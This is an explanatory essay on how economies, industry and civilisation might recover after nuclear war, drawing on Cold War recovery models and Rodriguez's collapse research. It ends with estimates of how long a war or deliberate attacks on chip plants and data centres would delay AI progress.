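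Paul Clark produced one of the first estimates of industrial recovery after a nuclear attack at RAND in 1958. He assumed an attack that destroyed the 50 largest US metropolitan areas, which held a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing capacity. He estimated that output would be 56% of its prewar level after one year. After ten years it would reach 89% if investment continued at a constant rate, or 128% if the survivors held consumption down for the first five years and put the difference into new plant. The higher figure depends on a government that can get hungry people to accept that delay.

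Other results were just as hopeful. In 1969 Bernard Sobin estimated that investing only $295 million in four kinds of food processing, including flour and rice milling, would raise the number of people the surviving economy could support from 151 million to 200 million. Francis Dresch and S. Baum found in 1973 that the economy could regain its prewar output within a decade of a heavy attack. They used the model to select the best investments in advance and warned readers to treat the result with caution.

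Estimates of how much a damaged economy could produce depended heavily on the assumptions behind them. In 1965 Henry Peskin calculated that one set of surviving factories could produce goods worth $754 a person if any mix of goods was acceptable, but only $123 if everyone had to receive a minimum of each necessity. In the same year J. Wright and B. Smith modelled an attack that left 82% of industrial capacity standing. They found that the economy could produce nothing if every industry had to use all of its prewar inputs, but that most of the surviving capacity could run once they dropped the inputs they judged unnecessary.

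Defenders of the optimistic results relied on substitution. Edward Pearsall designed attacks that created bottlenecks in single industries. He accepted that these could block recovery in the model, but argued that in practice people would find other suppliers, switch materials, use more labour and invest where it was most needed. Addington likewise argued that workers could run surviving machines for longer hours. Some engineering work supported this view. In 1980, Miller and Stratton described how to improvise a simple unit for making diesel from crude oil.

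The argument works better for diesel than for some less obvious goods. A 1977 study of aluminium by Block and colleagues used a table with 367 sectors and still found cheap inputs that had no suitable substitute. The table left out others, such as the heat-resistant brick that lines furnaces.

Critics also objected that the models took working institutions for granted. According to Hill, most of the models tacitly assumed sound money, property rights, courts, markets, and taxes that still left people a reason to work. He concluded that the numbers suggest what could happen if institutions did not get in the way. NTI overstates his confidence when it describes his review as finding that recovery could take just a few years. Dresch himself had made a similar criticism in a 1966 study with Ellis, in which he doubted that any model could usefully represent a whole society and called the attention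 researchers had paid to organisation "hopelessly limited".

Later modellers tried to include some of what was missing by using system dynamics, in which quantities such as stocks, plant and public confidence affect one another over time. In 1979, Gary Hill and Peter Gardiner simulated the 24 months after an attack and found that enough surviving plant did not guarantee recovery without good preparation and management. In 1980, Peterson and colleagues added psychological reactions and found a threshold of damage beyond which those reactions prevented recovery. The 1982 Cato Institute study suggested that recovery would take 40 or 50 years, if it was possible at all.

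*Nuclear Crash*, a 1987 MIT study, found that 240 weapons aimed at the energy industry, less than 1% of the American arsenal at the time, could leave survivors at near-medieval living standards for decades. NTI contrasts this finding with a senior Pentagon official's statement that the United States could recover from an all-out war in two to four years.

The optimists never fully answered the criticism about institutions. The system-dynamics models make a collapse plausible but don't show how likely it is, because modelers had to choose how strongly fear or mismanagement would reduce output, and no past war provided good data for that choice. NTI knows of no comprehensive study since the Cold War.

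### How long regrowth takes

A large war that cut output by 58% would leave 42% of the prewar level. If output then grew at a steady rate g, the time to return to 100% would be

t = ln(100 ÷ 42) ÷ ln(1 + g)

which is about 18 years at 5% growth and 9 years at 10%. These rates are not arbitrary. Clark's two investment paths imply growth of roughly 5% and 9% a year, and the West German and Japanese economies grew by about 8% to 9% a year in the 1950s. For Pakistan, with a 22% loss after a regional war, the same calculation gives about five years or two and a half.

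The calculation assumes that growth starts at once. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

| First years after the war | Return at 5% growth | Return at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth starts at once | 18 years | 9 years |
| Output is flat for 3 years | 21 years | 12 years |
| Output falls 10% a year for 5 years | 34 years | 20 years |
| Output falls 20% a year for 5 years | 46 years | 26 years |

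The second row resembles Germany before the currency reform, and the last two rows describe economies that are not viable at first. Stagnation delays recovery by its own length, but decline delays it by longer because the country must also regain the output it lost. If growth is later 5% a year, each extra year of decline at 10% a year delays recovery by about three years.

Recovery could also be faster than in the first row, because the fitted damage curve implies that only 26% to 43% of capacity would be lost. If survivors reconnected supply chains within two years, output could rise from 42% to between 57% and 74% before anyone built a new factory. At 5% growth after that, the whole recovery would take about 8 to 14 years.

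Returning to the prewar trend takes longer than returning to the prewar level. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, catching up with that trend takes about 30 years at 5% growth, or 11 to 12 years at 10%.

### How far 1945 is a guide

Germany and Japan had help from the United States, whose industry was intact. It supplied food, fuel, raw materials and credit, and from 1950 it bought goods from Japanese factories for the Korean War. After a large nuclear war, the United States would need help itself, whereas India and Pakistan could still receive aid after a regional one.

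Much of each country also survived the bombing. About 80% of the 300 or so cities that Davis and Weinstein studied, with 37% of the urban population, escaped almost entirely. Most skilled workers in the bombed cities survived. By comparison, Bickley, Crane and Pearsall assumed in a 1967 study that an attack killed 90 million Americans, roughly two fifths of the population. They still predicted a standard of living like that of the late 1950s, but the experience of Germany and Japan doesn't test that prediction.

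Products were simpler in 1945. A steelworks ran on valves, gauges and experienced staff, and a good machine shop could make many of its spare parts. By 1975, Van Horn and Crain were already worried that industry was replacing air-driven controls with electronic ones, which were more vulnerable to attack and relied on transistors and resistors from a few places. Modern plants rely far more on electronics, and many use control chips from other continents.

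German managers, like Ukraine's repair crews, had time to adapt between attacks because the damage was spread over several years. It is less clear how much this mattered, since the heaviest bombing of Japan came in the last five months of the war and Japan also recovered. Recovery therefore does not require a long campaign, but it may require peace, because in both countries the attacks ended before most of the rebuilding began.

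Survivors would have some advantages over Germans in 1945. A fall of 58% would leave the United States making roughly as much as it did in the early 1970s, when it was already a rich country. Survivors would also have far more vehicles, tools and technical knowledge than Germans had. But the factories of the early 1970s made a balanced range of goods. Winter warned that a calculation based on totals is likely to be too optimistic, because the mix of surviving factories would not match survivors' needs.

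### What separates recovery from continuing decline

A country recovers if repairs add more output each month than shortages take away. The first task is to find the input that limits all other production, which may be diesel, transformers or something as minor as furnace brick. Sobin's result shows how much a small investment in that input could achieve, at least in theory. A government that spread its repair crews evenly across all damaged industries would lose much of that benefit.

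Undamaged areas matter most, because they have to feed refugees, supply rescue teams and produce what the damaged areas no longer can. OTA thought that how well these areas performed would largely determine whether the Soviet Union reached viability. If fighting continued, the government would have to choose between keeping people at work there and sheltering them from the next attack.

Many Cold War planners wanted wage and price controls after a nuclear war, like those of the Second World War. Hill argued that officials would not know enough to set sensible prices after such uneven destruction, and that fixed prices would cause stagnation like Germany's. Dresch designed a national system for scheduling production through 509 regional institutions, then abandoned it because it would be too slow. Hill's case is strong for spare parts and investment, where local people know most. It is weaker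 for food and fuel in the first weeks, when high prices could starve the poor before supplies increased. Hill mostly leaves that phase to other studies in his review.

Some of the preparation is cheap. Governments could print a replacement currency in advance, an idea that American planners called "blue money", and exchange it for the old one at a rate that matched the supply of goods that remained. Winter suggested that a government could publish advisory prices, or guarantee the price of a few essentials, so that producers would know what was worth making.

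In the example's slower case, repairs add four units of output a month. When stocks run out in the eighth month, people go without eight of the 100 units they need. If hunger, people fleeing and idle machines then reduce output by more than four units a month, production starts to fall even though it has reached 88% of what the country requires. Starting with a tenth more stock, another 20 units, would have covered the shortages until output met the country's needs.

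## Whether industry could be rebuilt after a deep collapse

If production kept falling after stocks ran out, survivors could lose their factories and also the governments, schools and trade that any repair depends on. Estimates of what would follow rely on simple arithmetic, distant historical parallels and a good deal of judgement.

Luisa Rodriguez made the most detailed attempt in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), where she examined whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild basic technologies, supervised her research. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future*, advised on the wider project, and a later part of it drew on conversations with the risk researcher Haydn Belfield. Agreement among these four about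 recovery would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement among four separate studies. Dartnell and Rodriguez do disagree about collapse itself. Dartnell thinks civilization would probably collapse if half the population died, or even fewer, while Rodriguez expects some regions to keep functioning.

### How many people would survive

Rodriguez defines collapse as the simultaneous failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems. She considers three levels of population loss.

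| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

In one sentence of her post, she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the worst case, but this looks like a slip, because she says the opposite in both her summary and her conclusion. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell to some point between 80,000 and 8,000, before accounting for climate damage.

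The highest famine estimate for a nuclear war, about 6 billion deaths, would leave roughly 2 billion people alive. Her middle case is worse than that, and her example of the worst case is a war with both nuclear and biological weapons.

Survivors could live for a time on what was left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. In her post, Luisa Rodriguez estimates that these supplies would last billions of people several months to a year. She gave much lower figures in an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). If half the population died and the rest shared everything equally, supermarket food would last less than a week, and grain a week or two. The difference could mean hundreds of millions of deaths, but it matters less for extinction, because supplies last longer as the number of people falls. For 800,000 survivors, even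 the scarcest goods would last 50 years if none spoiled, so the real limit would be how quickly they spoiled.

Many people already know how to live without industry. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion are subsistence farmers, and expects at least a tenth of the survivors among them to keep the land and tools they need. Others would have to learn. She accepts that they could fail, as the Franklin expedition did when its more than 100 men died in an Arctic region where Inuit hunters lived well. But a popular survival handbook she checked contained almost all the knowledge that such explorers had lacked. Reading about a skill is much easier than practising it, however, and hungry people can't survive many failed attempts.

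Her main argument against extinction is that survivors would be scattered. If there are n groups and each has the same independent chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is

P = q<sup>n</sup>

For 800,000 survivors this gives:

| How survivors are grouped | Chance that each group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
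| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

The smallest of these results depend heavily on assuming that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 2% chance of something that would wipe out every group, such as a pathogen that reached them all, the risk of extinction is at least 2% however many groups there are. Rodriguez says that correlation would make the true risk higher than her formula gives, and mentions regional disasters, cold and a shared loss of trust as possible sources of correlation.

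Very small groups would also risk serious inbreeding, which a lasting population needs roughly 100 to 1,000 people to avoid. If the 800,000 lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Most could do this within a generation, unless fear of disease or violence kept them apart.

Rodriguez describes the work as a first step and reports spending only about an hour on some parts, including the scattering of survivors and the danger from natural disasters. She also left out the risks of a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, and survival in a permanently bad society. Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have quoted her 1-in-5,000 figure as if it covered every route from collapse to extinction. Others have objected, correctly, because the figure covers only the direct route.

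### People and knowledge

Rodriguez drafted a second piece, on stagnation, in 2019 and 2020. When she posted it in 2022, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and said she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely. The piece is still useful because she states each assumption separately.

Industry needs enough people for some to specialize. According to a summary of Dartnell's account, survivors who used crop rotation, manure and iron ploughs well could approach the productivity of British farms after the agricultural revolution. One farm worker could then support five other people, who would be free to smelt iron or teach. Farmers who grew barely enough to eat would struggle to reach that level, since a failed experiment with a new method could kill them. A small population also produces fewer new ideas, so poverty and low numbers can prolong each other.

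The population could recover fairly quickly by historical standards. At 1% growth a year, the world would make up a 90% loss in about 230 years and a 99.999% loss in nearly 1,200. At 0.1%, a rate more typical of hunter-gatherers, making up a 99.9% loss would take about 7,000 years. Past farming populations rarely grew at 1% for long, because famine and disease repeatedly cut them back, but they seldom had as much empty farmland as these survivors would.

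Written knowledge would almost certainly survive somewhere. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. Paper rots within years in humid places but can last for centuries in dry ones. She estimates that about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Many of these must be in the wetter parts of those countries, so fewer than 80,000 would be well preserved. Even about 800 libraries would preserve most of basic science, if people could still read the languages and began copying the books before they decayed.

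James Conant, the president of Harvard, worried about this after he watched the first nuclear test in 1945. He asked the university's librarian to consider microfilming the most important books and burying about ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan to microfilm 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

Practical skill is easier to lose. A smith judges the heat of iron by its colour, and a written description is a poor substitute for years of working beside someone who can do it. If only a few apprentices learn a skill, probably none of them will match the best teacher, and the skill can decline with each generation. Rodriguez cites islanders in Vanuatu who lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. Europeans largely forgot how to build with concrete for many centuries, even though the Pantheon was still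 standing in Rome.

Japan after 1868 is her best example in the other direction. Its government sent people to Europe to study industries and bring back machines to take apart, and the country industrialized within decades. But Japanese engineers could visit working factories, hire foreign teachers and buy replacement parts. People rebuilding after a worldwide collapse would have machines and manuals, but nobody to show them how a working factory ran.

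### Metals, tools and chemicals

Metal would be easier to get than it was when industry first developed. Ruined cities would contain huge amounts of iron, copper and aluminium that is already refined. Melting scrap takes less skill and energy than making iron from ore, and people have been making iron in blast furnaces for more than a thousand years. In the 1980s a machinist showed how to build a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and hobbyists have since built their own.

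Old tools would save even more time than old metal. A lathe needs a long, accurately cut screw, called a lead screw, to guide its cutting tool, and it took craftsmen 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise ones. Someone who found one good lead screw in a workshop could use it to cut others. But survivors would have to find it before it rusted, so old tools would help most if recovery began within decades.

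Some materials would be harder to get. Sulphuric acid is necessary for many fertilisers, explosives and batteries, but miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could make the acid from pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew enough chemistry. Phosphorus fertiliser would be scarce at first, but farmers could use crushed bones and manure. Rubber grows only in the tropics, so people elsewhere would need long-distance trade to get it. These shortages would slow recovery, but none of them looks likely to prevent it alone.

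### The dispute over fossil fuels

The best-known argument that industry could not return is that the first industrial revolution used up the fuel a second one would need. British miners began with coal close to the surface, and early oil drillers found deposits a few dozen metres down. Much of what is left lies deeper, under the sea, or in rock from which only modern equipment can extract it. A society with hand tools and a few steam engines might therefore not reach the fuel it needed to build better equipment.

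Rodriguez replies that a lot of coal is still near the surface. She points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. She said in the interview that one surface mine holds more coal than people used in roughly the first 60 years of the industrial revolution, and that survivors could dig it out with a shovel.

The example shows that plenty of coal remains, but not that a poor society could dig it out with shovels and move it cheaply. Miners there use some of the largest machines in the world to strip away thick layers of rock before they reach the coal, and they send it out by rail because no navigable river runs nearby. The coal is also poorly suited to making coke, the fuel of most blast furnaces. A fairer test would count the coal near water and farmland that people could reach with 18th-century methods,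 but neither her draft nor the interview gives such a count.

Charcoal could replace coal for making iron, brick and cement, and Brazil still produces a lot of it, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields two tonnes of charcoal a year, replacing Britain's 1850 coal output would take about 250,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of the United Kingdom. Britain had about 21 million people then, so a region of one million people using as much fuel per head would need only about 12,000 square kilometres. A population that small would have plenty of land after a deep collapse, so charcoal could support the early stages of recovery. Its supply would become a limit only as the population grew.

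Rivers and wind could supply mechanical power and later electricity. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That is enough to cover all the energy one average European uses, or a little over half of what an American uses. A village with one such windmill would still be poor by modern standards, but it could run pumps, lights and machine tools. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating river generators from car alternators, though an industrial society had made the parts.

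Defenders of the fuel argument can accept all this and still say that energy would cost too much. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft argues that industrialization raised living standards because output grew faster than population. If expensive fuel held output growth to 0.5% a year while the population grew by 1%, income per person would fall and families would have nothing to invest, which could trap society in lasting poverty rather than just slow its recovery.

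This argument is better than the claim that the fuel is gone, but it isn't conclusive, because scrap metal, better crops and knowledge of germs would all make survivors more productive than 18th-century workers were. Survivors could also skip some steps, for example by building efficient generators without first using wasteful steam engines for a century. Expensive energy would probably slow recovery, perhaps a great deal, but there is no strong reason to think it would prevent recovery everywhere.

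Each further collapse would make rebuilding harder, because each recovery would use up more of the accessible coal and old machines would rust or wear out. In the interview, Wiblin, Harris and Rodriguez also discussed a society that rebuilt on coal but was too small or too unskilled to make solar panels and nuclear reactors. It could warm the climate severely before it had an alternative to coal. Rodriguez called this one of the most plausible routes to stagnation.

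### Climate and political order

People in several parts of the world began farming independently after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. This suggests that farming comes fairly easily in a warm and steady climate, and that it may be very hard without one. Nuclear winter would last about a decade at most and would be milder in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, so it is unlikely to prevent farming permanently. Rodriguez worries more about extreme global warming, which could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. This is her biggest reason for raising her estimate of the likelihood of stagnation. If a war ended industry soon, it would also end most emissions, which would limit the warming but not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

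Industrialization began only once, in 18th-century Britain. The philosopher Karim Jebari has treated this as a reason to doubt that it would happen again. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a commentary on his talk, suggests in reply that British methods reached other countries within decades, before those countries had time for industrial revolutions of their own. The reply weakens Jebari's argument but doesn't show that industrialization was likely.

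Historians disagree about what the Industrial Revolution required. Some think growing markets were enough, and that Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing. Chinese workshops under the Song had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, but the expansion stalled when the dynasty fell in the 13th century. Other historians give more weight to natural resources and colonies, or to an unusual combination of high wages, cheap coal, secure property and respect for experiment. If that combination was necessary, survivors with libraries and scrap metal might still fail to rebuild industry because they lacked a government that protected people who invested in mills.

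Survivors might also turn against technology because it had caused the disaster. This would stop recovery only if almost every group refused almost every useful technology for centuries. A ban on nuclear weapons might last, but better ploughs would probably spread despite a ban, because communities that used them would grow faster.

### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez's starting point is how long industrialization might take if history ran again from the beginnings of farming. She assumes that the right conditions have the same chance of arising in every year, so the chance that they arise within t years is

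P(t) = 1 − e<sup>−t/m</sup>

where m is the average wait. With an average of 10,000 years, 90% of histories would industrialize between about 500 and 30,000 years after farming began. Her pessimistic version assumes that Britain was lucky and that only a tenth of histories would have industrialized so soon, which raises the average to about 90,000 years. One real case can't show which is closer to the truth.

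She then estimates how far surviving goods and knowledge would speed things up.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of industrialization |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other records | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialization. The average wait then falls to 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess, and to 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one.

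Most of the improvement comes from institutions and values, a factor Rodriguez calls "very speculative". Without it, her best guess becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years, and the upper end exceeds the 10,000 years she started from. Her estimate depends more on whether habits such as scientific testing and secure property would outlast the states that now support them, and less on coal or libraries.

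In the interview she suggested a couple of thousand years at most. One reader of her draft argued for about 200 years, even from a hunter-gatherer start, with a century to reach something like ancient Athens and another to rebuild industry, because people would have diagrams and know that aircraft were possible. This is reasonable, since people spent most of the first 10,000 years without knowing what to aim for. Recovery within a few centuries seems plausible if literate farming communities survive, but the pessimistic range is hard to rule out if they don't.

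### What could go wrong in the meantime

A long pre-industrial period would leave people exposed to disasters that an industrial society might prevent or survive. They couldn't deflect an asteroid, and after a huge volcanic eruption they couldn't ship in food from another continent. If the yearly chance of natural extinction is 1 in T, the chance of dying out during a pre-industrial period of t years is 1 − e<sup>−t/T</sup>.

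Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), whose work Rodriguez uses, estimated upper limits on this yearly chance from how long humans have survived. They concluded it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, based on the 200,000-year record of our species. They put it below 1 in 870,000 based on the longer record of the genus *Homo*.

| Delay | Yearly risk 1 in 14,000 | Yearly risk 1 in 87,000 | Yearly risk 1 in 870,000 |
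|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3,700 years | 23% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 33,000 years | 91% | 32% | 4% |

Rodriguez's table gives a 32% chance of surviving the longest delay at the highest yearly risk, whereas the formula gives about 9%. This discrepancy makes little difference to her conclusion, because she relies mainly on the lowest yearly risk, from which she estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. These percentages cover only natural extinction. Her calculation assumes that survivors would eventually industrialize if nothing killed them first, so it leaves out the chance of permanent stagnation.

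The lowest rate may also understate the risk to people after a collapse. Early humans had skills suited to the places where they lived, while the survivors of a war might be few, newly dependent on farming and concentrated in the south. But most natural disasters would leave many people alive. Geologists' estimates of the frequency of eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. Even at the highest frequency, the chance of one during a 3,700-year delay would be about 6%, and humans survived Toba.

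Further wars are probably a larger danger. Some nuclear weapons might survive the collapse, but without maintenance they would become unreliable within decades. A society that regained the industry of 1945 could build new ones, and it might have the same rivalries and less memory of what the last war had done. If civilization has a 95% chance of recovering from any single collapse, its chance of recovering from ten in a row is about 60%, even if fuel and salvage don't get scarcer each time.

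After a nuclear war alone, direct extinction seems the smallest of these risks, because people on several continents who already know how to farm would all have to die. Natural disasters add a risk of perhaps 0.4% to 4% if recovery is delayed by 3,700 years, and much less if it is delayed by a few centuries. Permanent stagnation could be more likely than either, but estimates of its probability are mostly guesswork. One reader of Rodriguez's draft thought that catastrophes of this kind would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 10%, a figure that also allows for the possibility that civilization recovers with worse values.

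## How long a war would delay computer chips and AI

If survivors needed centuries to rebuild industry, advanced AI would be delayed at least that long. After a war that left industry working in much of the world, the delay could last from months to decades. It would depend more on where the warheads fell than on how many there were, because a handful of countries make nearly all the hardware that AI runs on.

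### What advanced AI needs

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A chip plant then prints the design onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer, using lithography machines that project patterns of light. Other plants make the fast memory that supplies the processor with data, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. Companies install thousands of these units in data centres, which need steady power and cooling.

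| Stage | Main location | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | No new designs, though plants could keep making old ones |
| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | No new leading-edge plants, and harder repairs at existing ones |
| Leading-edge manufacturing and packaging | Taiwan | Almost no new AI chips |
| Fast memory | South Korea | Far fewer new AI chips |
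| Data centres | United States | Fewer chips in use until companies install more |

*What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all leading-edge chip manufacturing and packaging. Two of the three main memory makers are in South Korea.

The scarcest input limits the output of AI chips. If memory production fell to 30% of its pre-war level, AI chip production would soon fall to about 30% too, even if every plant in Taiwan were undamaged. Losing a data centre removes existing chips but does not stop the plants from making more.

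National figures for lost industrial output are therefore a poor guide to the effect on AI. A war that destroyed 1% of the world's industry could stop almost all production of AI chips if that 1% included TSMC's main plants. The National Academies' US-China war scenario involves a fifth as many warheads as their US-Russia scenario, but it could delay AI for longer if the war spread to Taiwan.

Electricity supply is a weak point even in places no warhead hits. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of nearly 3 gigawatts and around 8% of Taiwan's total. The data centres that run its chips use much more.

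### What could survive

Chips that survive the bombing will keep working if they have power and cooling, but they wear out. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could make more, only about a third would be left after five years.

Trained models are much easier to preserve. A model consists of numbers called weights, which developers store in ordinary computer files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal such files from American companies if it wanted to. Because the files are so easy to copy, it would be hard to destroy every copy. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so survivors could use prewar AI for years before anyone could train something better.

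Published research would survive in the same way. Practical skill is more fragile, as it is in other industries. A good part of TSMC's advantage comes from its engineers and from what a small number of individuals know, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on how a war over Taiwan would affect AI. A company could copy its production records to another continent in an afternoon, but training new staff to use them would take years.

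### How fast lost compute comes back

The formula for industrial recovery also gives the time that compute would take to return to its old level, once it includes any years without production:

t = w + ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g)

Here w is the number of years without production, s is the share of compute that survives, and g is the factor by which compute grows each year afterwards. The table covers the case where production resumes at once, so w is zero.

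| Compute lost | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 99% | 5 years | 17.6 years |

Both growth rates are illustrative. The higher one resembles an investment boom, in which companies buy many more chips each year and the chips keep improving. The lower one would fit an industry short of money, parts and power. Recovering from a 90% loss would take about two and a half years at the higher rate and about nine at the lower. If nobody made chips for the first four years, those figures would rise to about 6.5 and 13 years.

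As with industrial output, catching up with the old trend takes longer. Without a war, growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply compute by ten in two and a half years. After a 90% loss, reaching that level would take five years at the same growth rate, a delay of two and a half years. At 1.3-fold growth, it would take about 17.5 years, a delay of 15 years, so slow growth after the war could matter more than the initial destruction.

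The formula assumes that the whole industry has to grow back from what is left. If a war destroyed 90% of installed chips but chip plants kept producing on their prewar schedule, recovery would be much faster. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the plants would add 1.5 times the prewar stock in the first year, so they would replace the lost chips in about eight months. Two years after the attack, compute would be roughly two months behind where it would have been without the attack.

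Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides a rough check on these figures. It estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China and that this advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. That is a little less than the two and a half years in the table, perhaps because Chinese companies can copy American methods in peacetime.

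Better software could also make up for missing hardware. If each year researchers halved the compute needed for a given result, 1.3-fold annual growth in hardware would have the same effect as 2.6-fold growth. Recovering from a 90% loss would then take about 2.4 years instead of nine. However, researchers need compute to test their ideas, so software would probably improve more slowly after a large loss of hardware.

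### Sabotage as deterrence

Most of the work on destroying compute comes from a debate about deliberate sabotage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the AI policy think tank IAPS, summarises the argument that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a great power to fear for its survival if a rival alone is about to build superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task), and therefore to stop the rival by force. It might launch cyberattacks on data centres or physically attack computing and energy infrastructure. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

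Critics doubt the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but MAIM requires a state to attack preventively, so the state has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals could see enough of each other's progress to know this. Wildeford adds that a state could steal a model instead of attacking, and could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring a rival with better AI.

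The proposal also depends on sabotage having a lasting effect. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI, discusses an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky to enforce such a halt with airstrikes if necessary. A key assumption of Yudkowsky's proposal is that a successful attack would forestall smarter-than-human AI. If an attack delayed it by only a few months, a state would have little reason to risk a war.

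### A model of attacks on compute

In 2026 a researcher built a four-step model to estimate how long such attacks would delay AI in the United States and China.

1. Choose a milestone, such as superintelligence, and estimate the effective compute needed to train a model that capable. Effective compute is the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
2. Project how much compute each country will have. The model takes world growth from a published forecast, and uses data on known computing clusters to divide the total between and within countries. China starts with about 14% of world compute, and its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack because the author expects tighter controls on imports and smuggling.
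3. Estimate software progress, which depends partly on how much compute researchers have for experiments.
4. Remove the compute that an attack would destroy, project again, and measure how much later each country reaches the milestone.

| Attack | What it destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | 50% to 90% of a country's installed compute | Very little delay |
| Supply chain only | Leading-edge chip and packaging plants | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less effect late in AI development |
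| Both together | Installed compute and the plants | A similar peak delay, which shrinks more slowly |
| Both, with continued attacks | 90% of installed compute, the plants, and then 90% of new compute each month | The longest delays |

The first row fits the earlier arithmetic. While the plants keep running, each year adds more compute than the year before, so even a 90% loss of existing compute soon becomes a small part of the total. Destroying the plants matters much more because most of the compute that will ever exist hasn't been made yet. The author thinks that losing leading-edge manufacturing and packaging would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years, even if the makers of memory and lithography machines were undamaged.

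Destroying chip plants would delay AI more if the attack came early, before most of the compute needed for a future model had been made. Later, developers would already have much of that compute. Attacking data centres as well would make developers depend on new chips again, so the effect would last longer.

The author summarizes the results as a delay of roughly one to five years. In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. By then, AI is improving its own software so quickly that developers need less and less hardware. An attacker would also have to hit several dozen targets in a country with nuclear weapons, which the author considers extremely difficult.

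If an attacker destroyed 90% of all new chips indefinitely but left the plants alone, the delay would still be limited. If production would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the surviving 10% would grow at the same rate and stay about two and a half years behind the supply without attacks. To hold compute down for longer, the attacker would have to stop production from growing, so the model also includes attacks on the plants.

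### Pooling what is left

A government could respond to an attack by taking over the surviving compute and giving it to its leading AI company. In the model, the company receives 90% of the surviving compute and of later additions, and uses all of it for research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and plants. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading company can end up ahead of where it would have been without the attack.

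Suppose the leading company has a quarter of a country's compute and spends 37% of that on serving customers, the share the model assumes. Its research then uses about 16% of the national total. If an attack destroys 80% of the country's compute and the government gives 90% of the rest to the company's research, that research gets 18% of the original total. In this example, the attack would slow the leader's research only if it destroyed more than about 82% of the country's compute. Everyone else who needed computing, including hospitals, banks and rival AI companies, would be much worse off.

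### What the model leaves out

The model covers attacks on compute and its suppliers, but not a general economic collapse. It assumes that each country keeps building as fast as it had planned. The author accepts that attacks would frighten off investors and insurers, and suggests that governments might pay for new data centres themselves.

A large nuclear war would undermine most of these assumptions. Pooling compute requires a functioning government, a working grid, and networks between the surviving machines. A government with millions of hungry people would probably use its remaining diesel and transformers for farms and water pumps before data centres. The estimate of one to five years therefore applies to a limited attack on the AI industry. A nuclear war that destroyed chip plants along with much of the surrounding economy would probably cause a longer delay.

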